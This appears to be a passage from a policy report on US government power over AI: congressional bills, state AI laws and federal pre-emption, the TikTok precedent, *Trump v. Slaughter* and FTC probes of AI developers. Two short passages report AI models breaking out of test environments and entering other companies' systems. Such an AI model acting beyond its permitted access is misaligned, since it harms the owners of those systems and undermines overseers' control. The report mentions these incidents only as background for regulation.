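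Boeing couldn't afford to continue without government money. Congress has less financial power over AI development, because the leading companies raise most of their money privately. It has more over the government's own AI programmes, such as military and surveillance systems.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started Total Information Awareness after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to find terrorists by searching for patterns in huge collections of records, potentially including travel, medical and credit card data. Its director, John Poindexter, was a former national security adviser whose Iran-Contra convictions had been overturned on appeal. Newspapers and civil liberties groups on the left and right attacked the programme in late 2002. Early in 2003, Congress adopted an amendment by Senator Ron Wyden that restricted the programme's use on Americans and required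 a report on it. DARPA renamed it Terrorism Information Awareness, but critics were not satisfied, and Congress cut off its funding that September.

But the law made an exception for tools used in foreign intelligence, with details in a classified annex. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that at least two parts of the programme had moved, under new code names, to a research office at the headquarters of the National Security Agency. Congress had ended a public programme with broad domestic ambitions but allowed some of the work to continue in secret, where most members and nearly all voters couldn't follow it.

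### Bills on chip exports to China

Congress has a harder time controlling chip exports through spending, because the government doesn't pay for the chips. Members who wanted tighter controls in 2025 and 2026 therefore tried to pass new laws.

| Bill | What it would do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Make chip companies offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China | The Senate included it in its defence bill in October 2025; negotiators dropped it in December |
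| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export control law to foreigners who use controlled chips over the internet | The House passed it 369–22 in January 2026 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Give congressional committees 30 days to review chip sales to China, with a chance to block them | The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–2 in January 2026 |

The GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over Chinese buyers for advanced AI chips, came close to becoming law in 2025. Supporters, including Microsoft, argued that American companies and universities should not have to wait behind Chinese buyers. Nvidia replied that none of them were waiting and that the bill would restrict competition. The White House also opposed it. The Senate included the Act in its defence bill, which passed 77–20, but negotiators left it out of the final version, released on December 7. The next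 day, Trump announced that H200 chips could be sold to China. Negotiators did keep a separate section restricting American investment in Chinese AI and chip companies, so the defence bill still limited what the president could allow.

The AI OVERWATCH Act borrows from the procedure for arms sales and would share its weakness, which is that the president can veto a resolution blocking a chip sale he wants to approve. The 30-day waiting period could still matter, because a company may not want to defend a sale in public for that long. A stricter bill would forbid a sale unless Congress voted for it, so the president would have to find a majority.

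In November 2026 BIS itself dealt with part of the remote access problem by restricting the chips that foreign data centres use to serve Chinese companies. It can also reverse that rule without asking Congress, as it did with the AI Diffusion Rule.

### The frontier AI bills of December 2026

Members of Congress have also proposed regulating frontier AI, the most advanced models. Hashim and colleagues identify three serious bills as of early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

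| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, Democrat | Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats; Rep. Celeste Maloy, Republican |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Government approval before a model's release | Government safety standards, for internal use as well as release |
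| Stage | Revised version published | Introduced December 3 | Discussion draft published December 2 |

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the office ban fully automated AI research. The bill would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months.

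The case for the bill is that companies currently write their own safety rules. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs points to models that broke out of test environments and entered other companies' systems. Critics of strong regulation can reply that officials don't know how to measure the growth of capabilities well enough to set a limit, and that a mistaken limit would hold back useful research. They can also object on separation-of-powers grounds that all three bills would give the executive branch a large new power. After *Chadha*, a later Congress would probably need 290 representatives and 67 senators to take that power back from an unwilling president. A commerce secretary could use it against a company the president disliked. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise due process, which would help. An expiry date like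 the one in the Defense Production Act would give Congress more control.

The most immediate obstacle is time. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, when unfinished bills expire and sponsors have to reintroduce them. Committee approval doesn't guarantee a floor vote. House committees approved eleven AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing their leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

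Members also disagree about whether federal law should override state AI laws. The original FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. Trahan's revision would no longer override stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. A Senate draft would let the federal government block models and would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). More than a dozen groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, had urged senators to preserve state laws in a September letter published by ARI (2026), an advocacy group. A sponsor who concedes to one side risks losing votes from the other.

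AI companies also lobby over the details of legislation. Anthropic circulated a draft bill to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) considers the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act. He argues that it might even make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now, and that passing a weak law could use up Congress's willingness to act.

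Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so 41 senators can block them by continuing to debate or threatening to, which is known as a filibuster. Nominations and certain budget measures are exempt. Supporters of the filibuster say it forces the parties to write laws that last. The filibuster also protects what the executive branch is already doing, because a bill to stop it usually needs 60 votes, while an executive order doesn't need a vote in Congress.

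The president can also veto bills that Congress passes. In September Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump remained opposed to regulation. His administration has since moved towards more oversight. A White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, and Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise how the administration already handles new models. That could make Trump more willing to sign it. But he can change his own programme whenever he likes, and signing a statute would take away some of that freedom.

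### When courts strike down a popular law

A law can be unconstitutional even if it passes Congress by a large majority. In 1995, the Senate voted 84–16 for an amendment to keep indecent material on the internet away from children. The amendment became the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which set a prison term of up to two years for anyone who knowingly sent "indecent" material to a minor online or displayed "patently offensive" material where a minor could see it.

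The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups sued before the government could enforce these sections. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) the Supreme Court struck down nearly everything they had challenged, and no justice voted to uphold the law in full. The terms were so vague that people could not tell whether they covered a discussion of birth control or prison rape. Websites also had no cheap way to check a visitor's age, so the law would have suppressed much speech that adults had a right to read. The Court gave online speech the same strong protection as print, rejecting the government's argument that it could regulate the internet as it regulates broadcasting.

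Congress tried again in 1998 with a narrower criminal law, and courts blocked that as well. In 2000 Congress used its spending power instead, requiring libraries that accepted certain federal funds to install filters. The Supreme Court upheld this law in 2003.

AI bills face a similar risk to the extent that they control what models may express. A duty to report accidents or secure a model's weights is fairly safe. A requirement to get approval before releasing a model, as in the MONITOR Act, is at greater risk because courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people ask permission to publish. The government would argue that it was regulating what a model can do, such as help someone break into a power grid, rather than the ideas it conveys. That argument is stronger for a model that acts on its own than for one that only writes text.

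### The TikTok law

A law can win the approval of Congress, the president and the courts and still go unenforced. The Chinese company ByteDance owned the video app TikTok, and members of Congress feared that Beijing could use it to collect data on its 170 million American users or to influence what they saw. In March 2024 the House passed a bill, 352–65, requiring ByteDance to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Senate hesitated, so House leaders put a revised version into a package of aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan. The package passed the House 360–58 and the Senate 79–18, and President Biden signed it on April 24.

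The law gave ByteDance until January 19, 2025, to sell TikTok. If it did not, app stores could no longer distribute the app and American companies could no longer host it. The penalty was up to $5,000 per user, or up to $850 billion if every American user counted. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, but only after certifying to Congress that a sale was well advanced and that binding agreements were in place.

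TikTok and a group of its users argued that the law violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld it on January 17, two days before the deadline. The justices accepted that the law affected speech, but they found that protecting Americans' data from China was a good reason for Congress to pass it and had nothing to do with the content of the videos.

Biden left enforcement to Trump, who took office on January 20. TikTok had briefly shut down in the United States and come back after Trump promised to help. On his first day, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. No sale was close enough to qualify for an extension, and he didn't certify one. He issued further orders in April, June and September. The September order approved a proposed deal and allowed 120 more days to complete it.

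Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their app stores until February, when they received letters from Attorney General Pam Bondi. She told technology companies that they had broken no law by serving TikTok and that her department was giving up any claims against them. She argued that the ban had to yield to the president's national security and foreign affairs powers. Trump was setting aside an explicit statute that the Supreme Court had just upheld, which put him at what Justice Jackson called the "lowest ebb" of presidential power.

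No court ruled on that argument. The companies facing penalties under the law had no reason to challenge a decision not to penalize them, and courts rarely order the government to enforce a law. Congress couldn't compel enforcement by withholding the money for it either, and most members didn't push very hard. Public support for a TikTok ban had also fallen, from 50% in March 2023 to 34% in early 2025, according to Pew Research Center surveys.

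The deal closed on January 22, 2026, about a year after the deadline. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, each took 15% of a new American company, and ByteDance kept just under 20%, the most the law allows. The administration can argue that by waiting, it got Congress the sale it wanted without taking a popular app away from its users. But the law also bars the new company from cooperating with ByteDance on a recommendation algorithm, and ByteDance licensed its algorithm to the buyers. Trump decided this was acceptable, a judgment the law left to the president.

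Giving the commerce secretary the power to block dangerous models will do little under a president who doesn't want to block any. The SAFE AI Act's liability rules would be harder for a president to leave unenforced if people harmed by a model could sue its developer themselves.

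## State laws and the limits of federal pre-emption

State governments can regulate AI and enforce their own laws even when federal officials would rather not regulate it. The Trump administration sees many state AI laws as a threat to the industry and has tried to remove them through Congress, the courts, federal grants and regulatory agencies.

### What it takes to override a state law

The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a valid federal statute displaces, or pre-empts, any state law that conflicts with it. Congress can pre-empt state laws explicitly. Courts also find pre-emption when nobody could obey both laws, or when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left states no room to regulate it. An agency's rule can pre-empt state law too, but only if Congress gave the agency power over the subject.

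An executive order can't override state AI laws by itself, because it is an instruction to federal officials. The closest precedent is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). An international court had ruled that the United States violated a treaty by not telling arrested Mexicans that they could contact their consulate. President George W. Bush then issued a memorandum telling state courts to reconsider those cases. Texas refused, and the Supreme Court held 6–3 that Bush could not set aside Texas's procedural rules without authority from Congress. Presidents have somewhat more power when they make agreements with foreign governments, but Trump's order on state AI laws isn't based on such an agreement.

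Under the anti-commandeering rule, even Congress can't order state officials to carry out federal policy. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down part of a federal gun law that made local sheriffs run background checks on buyers. In 2018 it applied the same rule to a federal law that stopped states from legalising sports betting. The Court said a pre-emption law has to regulate private parties, for example by giving companies a right to operate free of state rules. A statute letting developers sell any model that meets a federal standard would easily meet this requirement. A law that simply told state legislatures not to pass AI laws would be easier to challenge, although courts have accepted similar wording in a law deregulating airlines.

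Congress can also offer states money with conditions. In 1987 the Supreme Court let it withhold 5% of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. The conditions must be clear, relate to the purpose of the grant and leave states a real choice. In 2012 the Court found that Congress had left states no real choice by threatening to take away all of a state's existing Medicaid money, which was more than 10% of a typical state's budget.

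The president can attach conditions to federal grants only if Congress has authorised those conditions, and judges sometimes disagree about whether it has. In Trump's first term, appeals courts split over whether the Justice Department could attach immigration conditions to police grants.

### The moratorium Congress rejected

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senate Republicans wanted to use a procedure that avoids the filibuster but is reserved for budget matters. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore made the moratorium a condition of grants from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund for extending high-speed internet.

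Cruz's version added $500 million to the fund. In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, Senator Maria Cantwell objected that this was just 1.2% of the programme, yet every state receiving BEAD money would have to give up regulating AI. She argued that the text let the government cancel grants it had already committed and attach the condition when it awarded them again. Cruz said the condition covered only the new money.

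Many Republican governors and attorneys general opposed the moratorium as well. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican whose state protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then abandoned it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because Cruz and other supporters of pre-emption voted for the amendment once the compromise had collapsed.

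House leaders tried again that autumn to put pre-emption in the annual defence bill. Thirty-six attorneys general from both parties objected, and negotiators left it out, according to Particle News' *Bipartisan State Attorneys General Urge FCC Not to Override State AI Laws*. The negotiators released the final text on December 7, and Trump signed Executive Order 14365 four days later.

### What the December 2025 order produced

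In his executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump conceded that his administration "must act with the Congress" to create a national standard. In the meantime, he told agencies to use the powers they already had.

| What Trump ordered | Deadline | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Justice Department creates a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | January 10 | The department went to court over Colorado's law and filed a statement in a case about Minnesota's; it has not won a ruling against a state |
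| The Commerce Department lists "onerous" state AI laws | March 11 | Deadline missed; apparently still no list |
| Commerce denies leftover BEAD money to the listed states | March 11 | Deadline missed; states were still waiting for guidance at the end of September |
| Other agencies consider similar conditions on their grants | None | No sign by June that any state had lost money |
| The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considers a national reporting standard for AI models | 90 days after the Commerce list | Apparently waiting for the list |
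| The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains when its statute pre-empts state AI laws | March 11 | Proposed on July 1; still not final |
| White House advisers recommend a pre-emption statute | None | Four-page framework published on March 20; no statute |

Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) points out that the agencies had little time to develop new policies that could survive in court. Even a finished list of onerous state laws would not cancel any of them. That would take a lawsuit and an injunction, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*.

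The Justice Department already has the authority to sue a state, but it needs a legal argument. One argument in the order is that state AI laws regulate companies beyond the state's borders. Courts stop states from discriminating against interstate commerce or burdening it excessively. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how pigs must be housed if their meat is sold there, even though nearly all of the farms were in other states. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) adds that if judges accepted this argument for AI, it might also defeat the laws on age checks and social media that Republican states have passed.

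The threat to BEAD money could affect more states. After approving every state's construction plans, the government expected to have $21 billion left, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*. The programme's statute gives the Commerce Department some discretion over how states use leftover money. Trump also told the department to explain how differing state AI laws endanger broadband projects, presumably because courts ask whether a condition relates to the grant's purpose.

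The legislative history makes that explanation harder to defend. Congress put no condition about AI in the 2021 statute, and only five months before the order, the Senate removed a condition very similar to the order's from a bill. The case partly resembles *Youngstown*, in which Congress had considered and rejected the power that Truman claimed. The order denies money only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", and federal law may not allow the government to withhold much.

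A state can also accept the funding and dispute its conditions. Neenan (2026) reports in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* that California did this in November over conditions that affect its rules on internet providers.

The FTC Act prohibits companies from deceiving consumers. In its proposed statement, the FTC reasons that a developer may deceive consumers if it secretly distorts a model's answers for ideological ends. The FTC adds that a state law requiring such distortion is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme."

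The principle is sound, since a company can't obey both a state law that requires it to deceive people and a federal law that forbids deception. But the FTC can't settle whether a particular state law requires deception just by issuing a statement. In 2009 the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's declaration that its approval of drug labels pre-empted lawsuits under state law. The digital rights group EFF (2026) also argues that the FTC would violate the First Amendment by judging which AI outputs are accurate, and that a vague policy would help officials put improper pressure on developers. A developer might change its model to avoid an investigation even if no judge would uphold the policy.

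The FCC has an even weaker claim to pre-empt state AI laws. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, said it would open a proceeding and was "open-minded on where that goes", according to FedScoop. The FCC can pre-empt state rules that keep companies out of telecommunications, but Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down* reports that the attorneys general told the agency state AI laws are not "remotely related" to such rules. Public Knowledge's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* suggests that the administration chose the FCC because no other agency with pre-emption power had even a vague connection to AI.

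### Why Colorado replaced its law

Trump's order singled out one state law, Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Developers and the businesses using their systems would have had to assess the risks and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The order said the law might force models to produce false results to avoid unequal outcomes. Supporters replied that biased systems are often inaccurate.

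xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department both challenged the law in court. On May 14, 2026, before any judge had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, said that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The FTC's July proposal still used the old law as its main example, although Colorado had already repealed it, as Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, notes.

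Federal pressure is probably not the main reason Colorado retreated. Polis, a Democrat, had doubts when he signed the original law and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. Businesses complained about the cost of complying. In August 2025, months before Trump's order, legislators postponed the law to June 30, 2026. By then, Polis had already supported a federal moratorium. As the new date approached, legislators had to change the law, delay it again or let businesses face requirements the governor disliked.

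Other states were also moving away from this kind of law. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen 2026) describes a "near total collapse" of broad protections against algorithmic discrimination. Before the order, governors had vetoed or weakened several ambitious AI bills because they thought the bills were too hard on the industry. Colorado's legislature would probably have weakened its law even without the lawsuits, though they gave the law's critics another argument and may have affected how much of it survived.

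### Minnesota's ban on "nudification"

A Minnesota law bars companies from letting people use their websites, apps or software to create realistic nude images of someone from an ordinary photograph. A company can owe up to $500,000 per violation, even if it didn't know what the user was doing. Minnesota stood by the law when xAI sued over it.

xAI argued that the law restricts too much speech and so violates the First Amendment. It said that it already forbids users from making sexual images of real people without consent. Its objection to liability without fault is a serious one, because a company could owe a large penalty after a user got around reasonable safeguards. Minnesota can answer that the victims are harmed either way, and that the company is in a much better position than they are to prevent it.

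In a statement filed on August 18, the Justice Department argued that Minnesota's law reaches further than federal law and warned that heavy state regulation could slow the industry, but it took no position on whether the judge should block the law (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). States can normally go further than federal law unless Congress has said otherwise.

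On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank denied xAI a preliminary injunction. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists his reasons. xAI had sued about three months after Minnesota passed the law and asked for emergency relief only three days before it took effect. The delay suggested that the company didn't face immediate harm, and Frank found no irreparable harm. He also held that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply" towards the state. xAI appealed the same day.

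Frank did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its First Amendment claim, so the ruling doesn't establish that the law is constitutional, but it keeps the law in force while the case continues. When Xiaomi and WuXi successfully challenged the Pentagon's blacklist, they had acted within weeks.

### State lawsuits against OpenAI

States can also act against AI companies under laws that don't mention AI. On October 14, 2026, eight attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. Zweifel-Keegan's *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* explains that the attorneys general coordinated the cases and relied on state laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. Florida, a Republican state, had sued in June. OpenAI says that it has built strong protections for young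 users and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

The White House can't tell these attorneys general to drop a case, because voters elect most of them and none of them answers to the president. Trump's order also gives the Justice Department no obvious way to stop the suits, because the states are using ordinary consumer laws and the order's complaints are about laws written for AI.

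Congress could limit what states may investigate by passing a broad pre-emption statute. When a coalition of states subpoenaed OpenAI on June 12, the White House and Congress were discussing a deal to pre-empt some state AI laws in return for a children's online safety law, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026). But most of the serious proposals, including the original FRONTIER Act, would not pre-empt general consumer law.

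If the attorneys general win, or settle on terms that change how OpenAI tests its models, the company may find it impractical to limit those changes to eight states. Companies that sell one model nationwide often face this problem, which is a large part of the argument for a national rule.

### One national rule or many state laws

House Republicans Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy have called New York a "de facto national regulator" because its law on the most advanced models applies broadly, according to S&P Global. A developer in Texas may have to follow New York's rules without being able to vote there. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce partly to prevent states from imposing their policies on each other.

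Following different state laws also costs money. A large developer can hire lawyers to track 50 legislatures, but a start-up may not be able to. Supporters of pre-emption add that needless delays could help China. Rep. Gabe Evans's office argues in a letter that general laws already protect consumers from many of the risks. Some of the administration's critics also want a national rule. Techdirt's Mike Masnick, who mocked the order, thinks a single federal solution would be much better than 50 state ones.

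The argument for state laws is strongest while Congress has no national solution. The proposed moratorium would have removed state rules for ten years without replacing them. States can also try different approaches, and a mistake in a Colorado law is easier to correct than one in a federal statute. State enforcement matters even if Congress acts, because a president can decline to enforce a federal law, as Trump did with the TikTok ban.

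Most state officials who oppose pre-emption don't oppose federal regulation. In September a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress for a comprehensive AI law (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). A federal minimum that states could exceed would meet their main concern, but companies would still face different rules in different states. The case for full pre-emption is stronger for technical matters such as how to test a model, where differences between states add cost but little protection, than for lawsuits over fraud or injuries, which states have long handled.

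### Did the order deter state legislation?

States enacted 109 AI laws in the first half of 2026, according to Brennen's count at New York University, down from 121 in the same period of 2025. The number of states enacting at least one fell more sharply, from 39 to 29. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that legislators introduced more AI bills than the year before, including in Republican states.

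The fall in the number of states passing AI laws is weak evidence of deterrence. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular legislative sessions only in odd-numbered years, which could account for four of the ten missing states. Ten states, including California, had not yet passed an AI law but were still in session on July 1.

Party and money don't explain the pattern either. About 61% of states under full Republican control had passed an AI law, compared with 69% of those under full Democratic control. States without a new law had been awarded more BEAD money on average, $920.9 million compared with $742.2 million for states with one. This is weak evidence that states with more to lose were more careful, because moving California alone into the group with new laws reverses the difference.

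The order may have had more effect on what legislators chose to regulate. Trump had told his advisers not to recommend pre-empting state laws on child safety or data centres. States passed 28 laws on data centres and 14 on companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. Eight of the chatbot laws were in Republican-controlled states. Brennen thinks the exemptions may have made these subjects seem safer to regulate, although both would have attracted attention anyway after reports of chatbots harming children and of rising electricity bills.

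Laws on frontier models spread more slowly. California enacted one in 2025, and New York's governor signed another later that year, about a week after Trump's order. But by July 2026, only Illinois looked likely to join them that year. The Illinois bill, which requires developers to hire independent auditors, passed almost unanimously. Its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, responded to Trump's threat by saying that Illinois is "pretty independent."

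Republican legislators had more reason to listen to the White House, which contacted them directly about bills it disliked. In February 2026 it opposed a Republican-sponsored Utah bill that would have required developers of advanced models to publish safety plans, and the bill failed. A popular president needs no statutory authority to lobby legislators of the same party, and nobody can challenge that lobbying under the APA.

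The order therefore probably deterred some laws on advanced models, especially in Republican states, without doing much to reduce state regulation overall. The Commerce Department can keep up some of the pressure just by leaving its list unpublished, because states don't know which laws would cost them broadband money and it is hard to sue over a penalty that no one has imposed.

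## Officials, independent agencies and companies that can refuse

A president can't personally review licence applications, file lawsuits or write software, so almost every way of using government influence over AI depends on other people, who sometimes refuse to cooperate. On October 20, 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy also refused and left. The next official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order within hours, but the public outcry was so great that three days later Nixon agreed to hand over the tapes the prosecutor had been seeking.

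### Checks inside the executive branch

In *Toward Internal Separation of Powers* (2006), the law professor Neal Katyal proposed making this kind of resistance more systematic. He argued that Congress had largely stopped restraining the president and often passed open-ended statutes that left the major decisions to him. He thought the next best option was to make parts of the executive branch check each other.

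Katyal wanted agencies to have overlapping duties, so that the State and Defense departments, for example, would have to persuade each other. He also wanted stronger protection for career officials who object. The State Department already has a Dissent Channel that lets employees send objections to senior officials. He also wanted a neutral official to settle legal disputes between agencies. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel does this now, but it also advises the president, which gives it a reason to tell him what he wants to hear. The president could still overrule the neutral official, so Katyal's scheme would make a bad decision slower and more visible but wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

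The Pentagon bypassed an internal check when it let its negotiator, Emil Michael, write the risk assessment of Anthropic. The check had an effect only because Judge Lin treated the bypass as a legal defect. Katyal had suggested that courts could encourage internal checks similarly, by refusing to defer to some presidential legal interpretations that had bypassed them.

Career officials now have less protection than when Katyal wrote. Most of those who lose their jobs can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, but the Supreme Court has let President Trump dismiss members of that board, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In January 2025 Trump also ordered agencies to move career staff who influence policy into a category that makes them easier to fire. The government's personnel office estimated that this would affect about 50,000 jobs. The administration argues that unelected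 officials shouldn't be able to obstruct an elected president. Job protections do protect officials who delay lawful orders because they dislike them, as well as those who block illegal orders.

Inspectors general investigate waste and misconduct inside agencies and report to Congress, but they can't stop a programme. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate the inspectors, because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again.

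### *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress gave some agencies more independence than ordinary departments have. Five commissioners run the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and by statute the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In 1935 the Supreme Court upheld this limit in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*.

In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and didn't accuse them of misconduct. Slaughter sued, and on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can remove FTC commissioners at will.

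Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one person, who must be able to dismiss the people who exercise it for him. The FTC writes binding rules, investigates companies, decides cases and files lawsuits, and Roberts considered all of this executive work. He also argued that voters can't tell whom to blame when officials don't answer to anyone the voters elected. He quoted a 2001 article in which Elena Kagan, then a law professor, wrote that insulating agencies from the president tends to increase Congress's influence over them.

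Kagan, now a justice, joined Sonia Sotomayor's dissent, in which Sotomayor wrote that the ruling produces "a President who emerges with far greater power than ever before", according to FedManager's *Supreme Court Narrows 90-Year-Old Limits on Presidential Removal Power*. Slaughter said the ruling would let presidents replace watchdogs with "lapdogs".

The Court left some exceptions open. In a second case that day, it let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, stay in office for now because the administration had not let her argue her side before firing her (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). Roberts also distinguished agencies that act against companies from bodies that only gather and publish information.

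The bills that would put an AI regulator in the Commerce Department therefore can't do much to protect the regulator's head from the president. Before *Slaughter*, Congress could have created an independent commission inside the department, as it did for energy regulation inside the Energy Department. The table applies the Court's reasoning to the jobs such a regulator might have.

| What an AI body would do | Could Congress protect its head from dismissal? |
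|---|---|
| Write binding safety rules | No |
| Approve or block models | Almost certainly not |
| Sue or fine developers | No |
| Hear developers' appeals as a specialised court | Unsettled |
| Investigate accidents and publish findings | Possibly |

Congress could give accident investigations to a body separate from the regulator, with no power to punish anyone. Its findings would not bind the regulator, but a commerce secretary who approved a model after a critical public report would have to explain why. The outside evaluators in the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts could provide a similar check, since a president can't fire a private organisation's staff. They would be a weaker check if the regulator could choose them and drop the ones it disliked.

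For existing agencies, *Slaughter* has an effect similar to *Chadha*'s. In earlier removal cases, the Court struck down officials' job protection and left the rest of the statute in force, so the president gains control of powers that Congress granted on the understanding that he would not control them.

### The FTC investigates Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). On October 14 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each. It asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). On October 26 it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

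The FTC has good reason to investigate. Both companies' models had broken into outside systems during tests, and the agency has long had the power to examine whether a company misled customers about safety. Trump also has a legitimate interest in how the agency uses that power, and after *Slaughter*, voters can hold him responsible for it.

The ruling also makes it easier for a president to use investigations to reward or punish companies, because he can now fire a commissioner who refuses to open a case against a critic or to drop one against an ally. The 2025 dismissals also left the commission with no Democrat who could read the confidential files and publish a dissent.

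The four officials leading Trump's Super Intelligence Force include Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, and Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic. The force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). But Ferguson can issue FTC subpoenas, so a developer may hesitate to ignore the force's instruction to hire safety auditors.

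In its October filing to sell shares, Anthropic warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, says the FTC's focus on the company appears to confirm that warning. The evidence that the scrutiny is disproportionate is thin so far, because OpenAI received a similar demand for documents and an FTC spokesperson said that people at other companies had also received demands to testify.

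Courts can still restrain the FTC. The agency can't punish a company for ignoring a civil demand until a judge enforces it, and the company can argue that the demand is retaliation for its speech. On that ground, a judge in August 2025 temporarily blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, a liberal group that criticises conservative media. Ferguson has given AI companies some material for a similar argument. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that he accused them of trying to panic Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors.

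### Apple and the locked iPhone

Companies can refuse too, often more easily than officials can, because the president can't fire their executives. In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered the husband's work iPhone, issued by the county health department, and had a warrant to search it. But the FBI couldn't unlock the phone, which might erase its data after ten wrong passcode guesses.

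On February 16, 2016, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable an iPhone's auto-erase function and let the FBI try passcodes rapidly by computer. The FBI needed Apple because iPhones accept only system software that Apple has digitally signed. The order relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders that help them carry out their work.

Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, refused publicly, and the company's lawyers gave several reasons.

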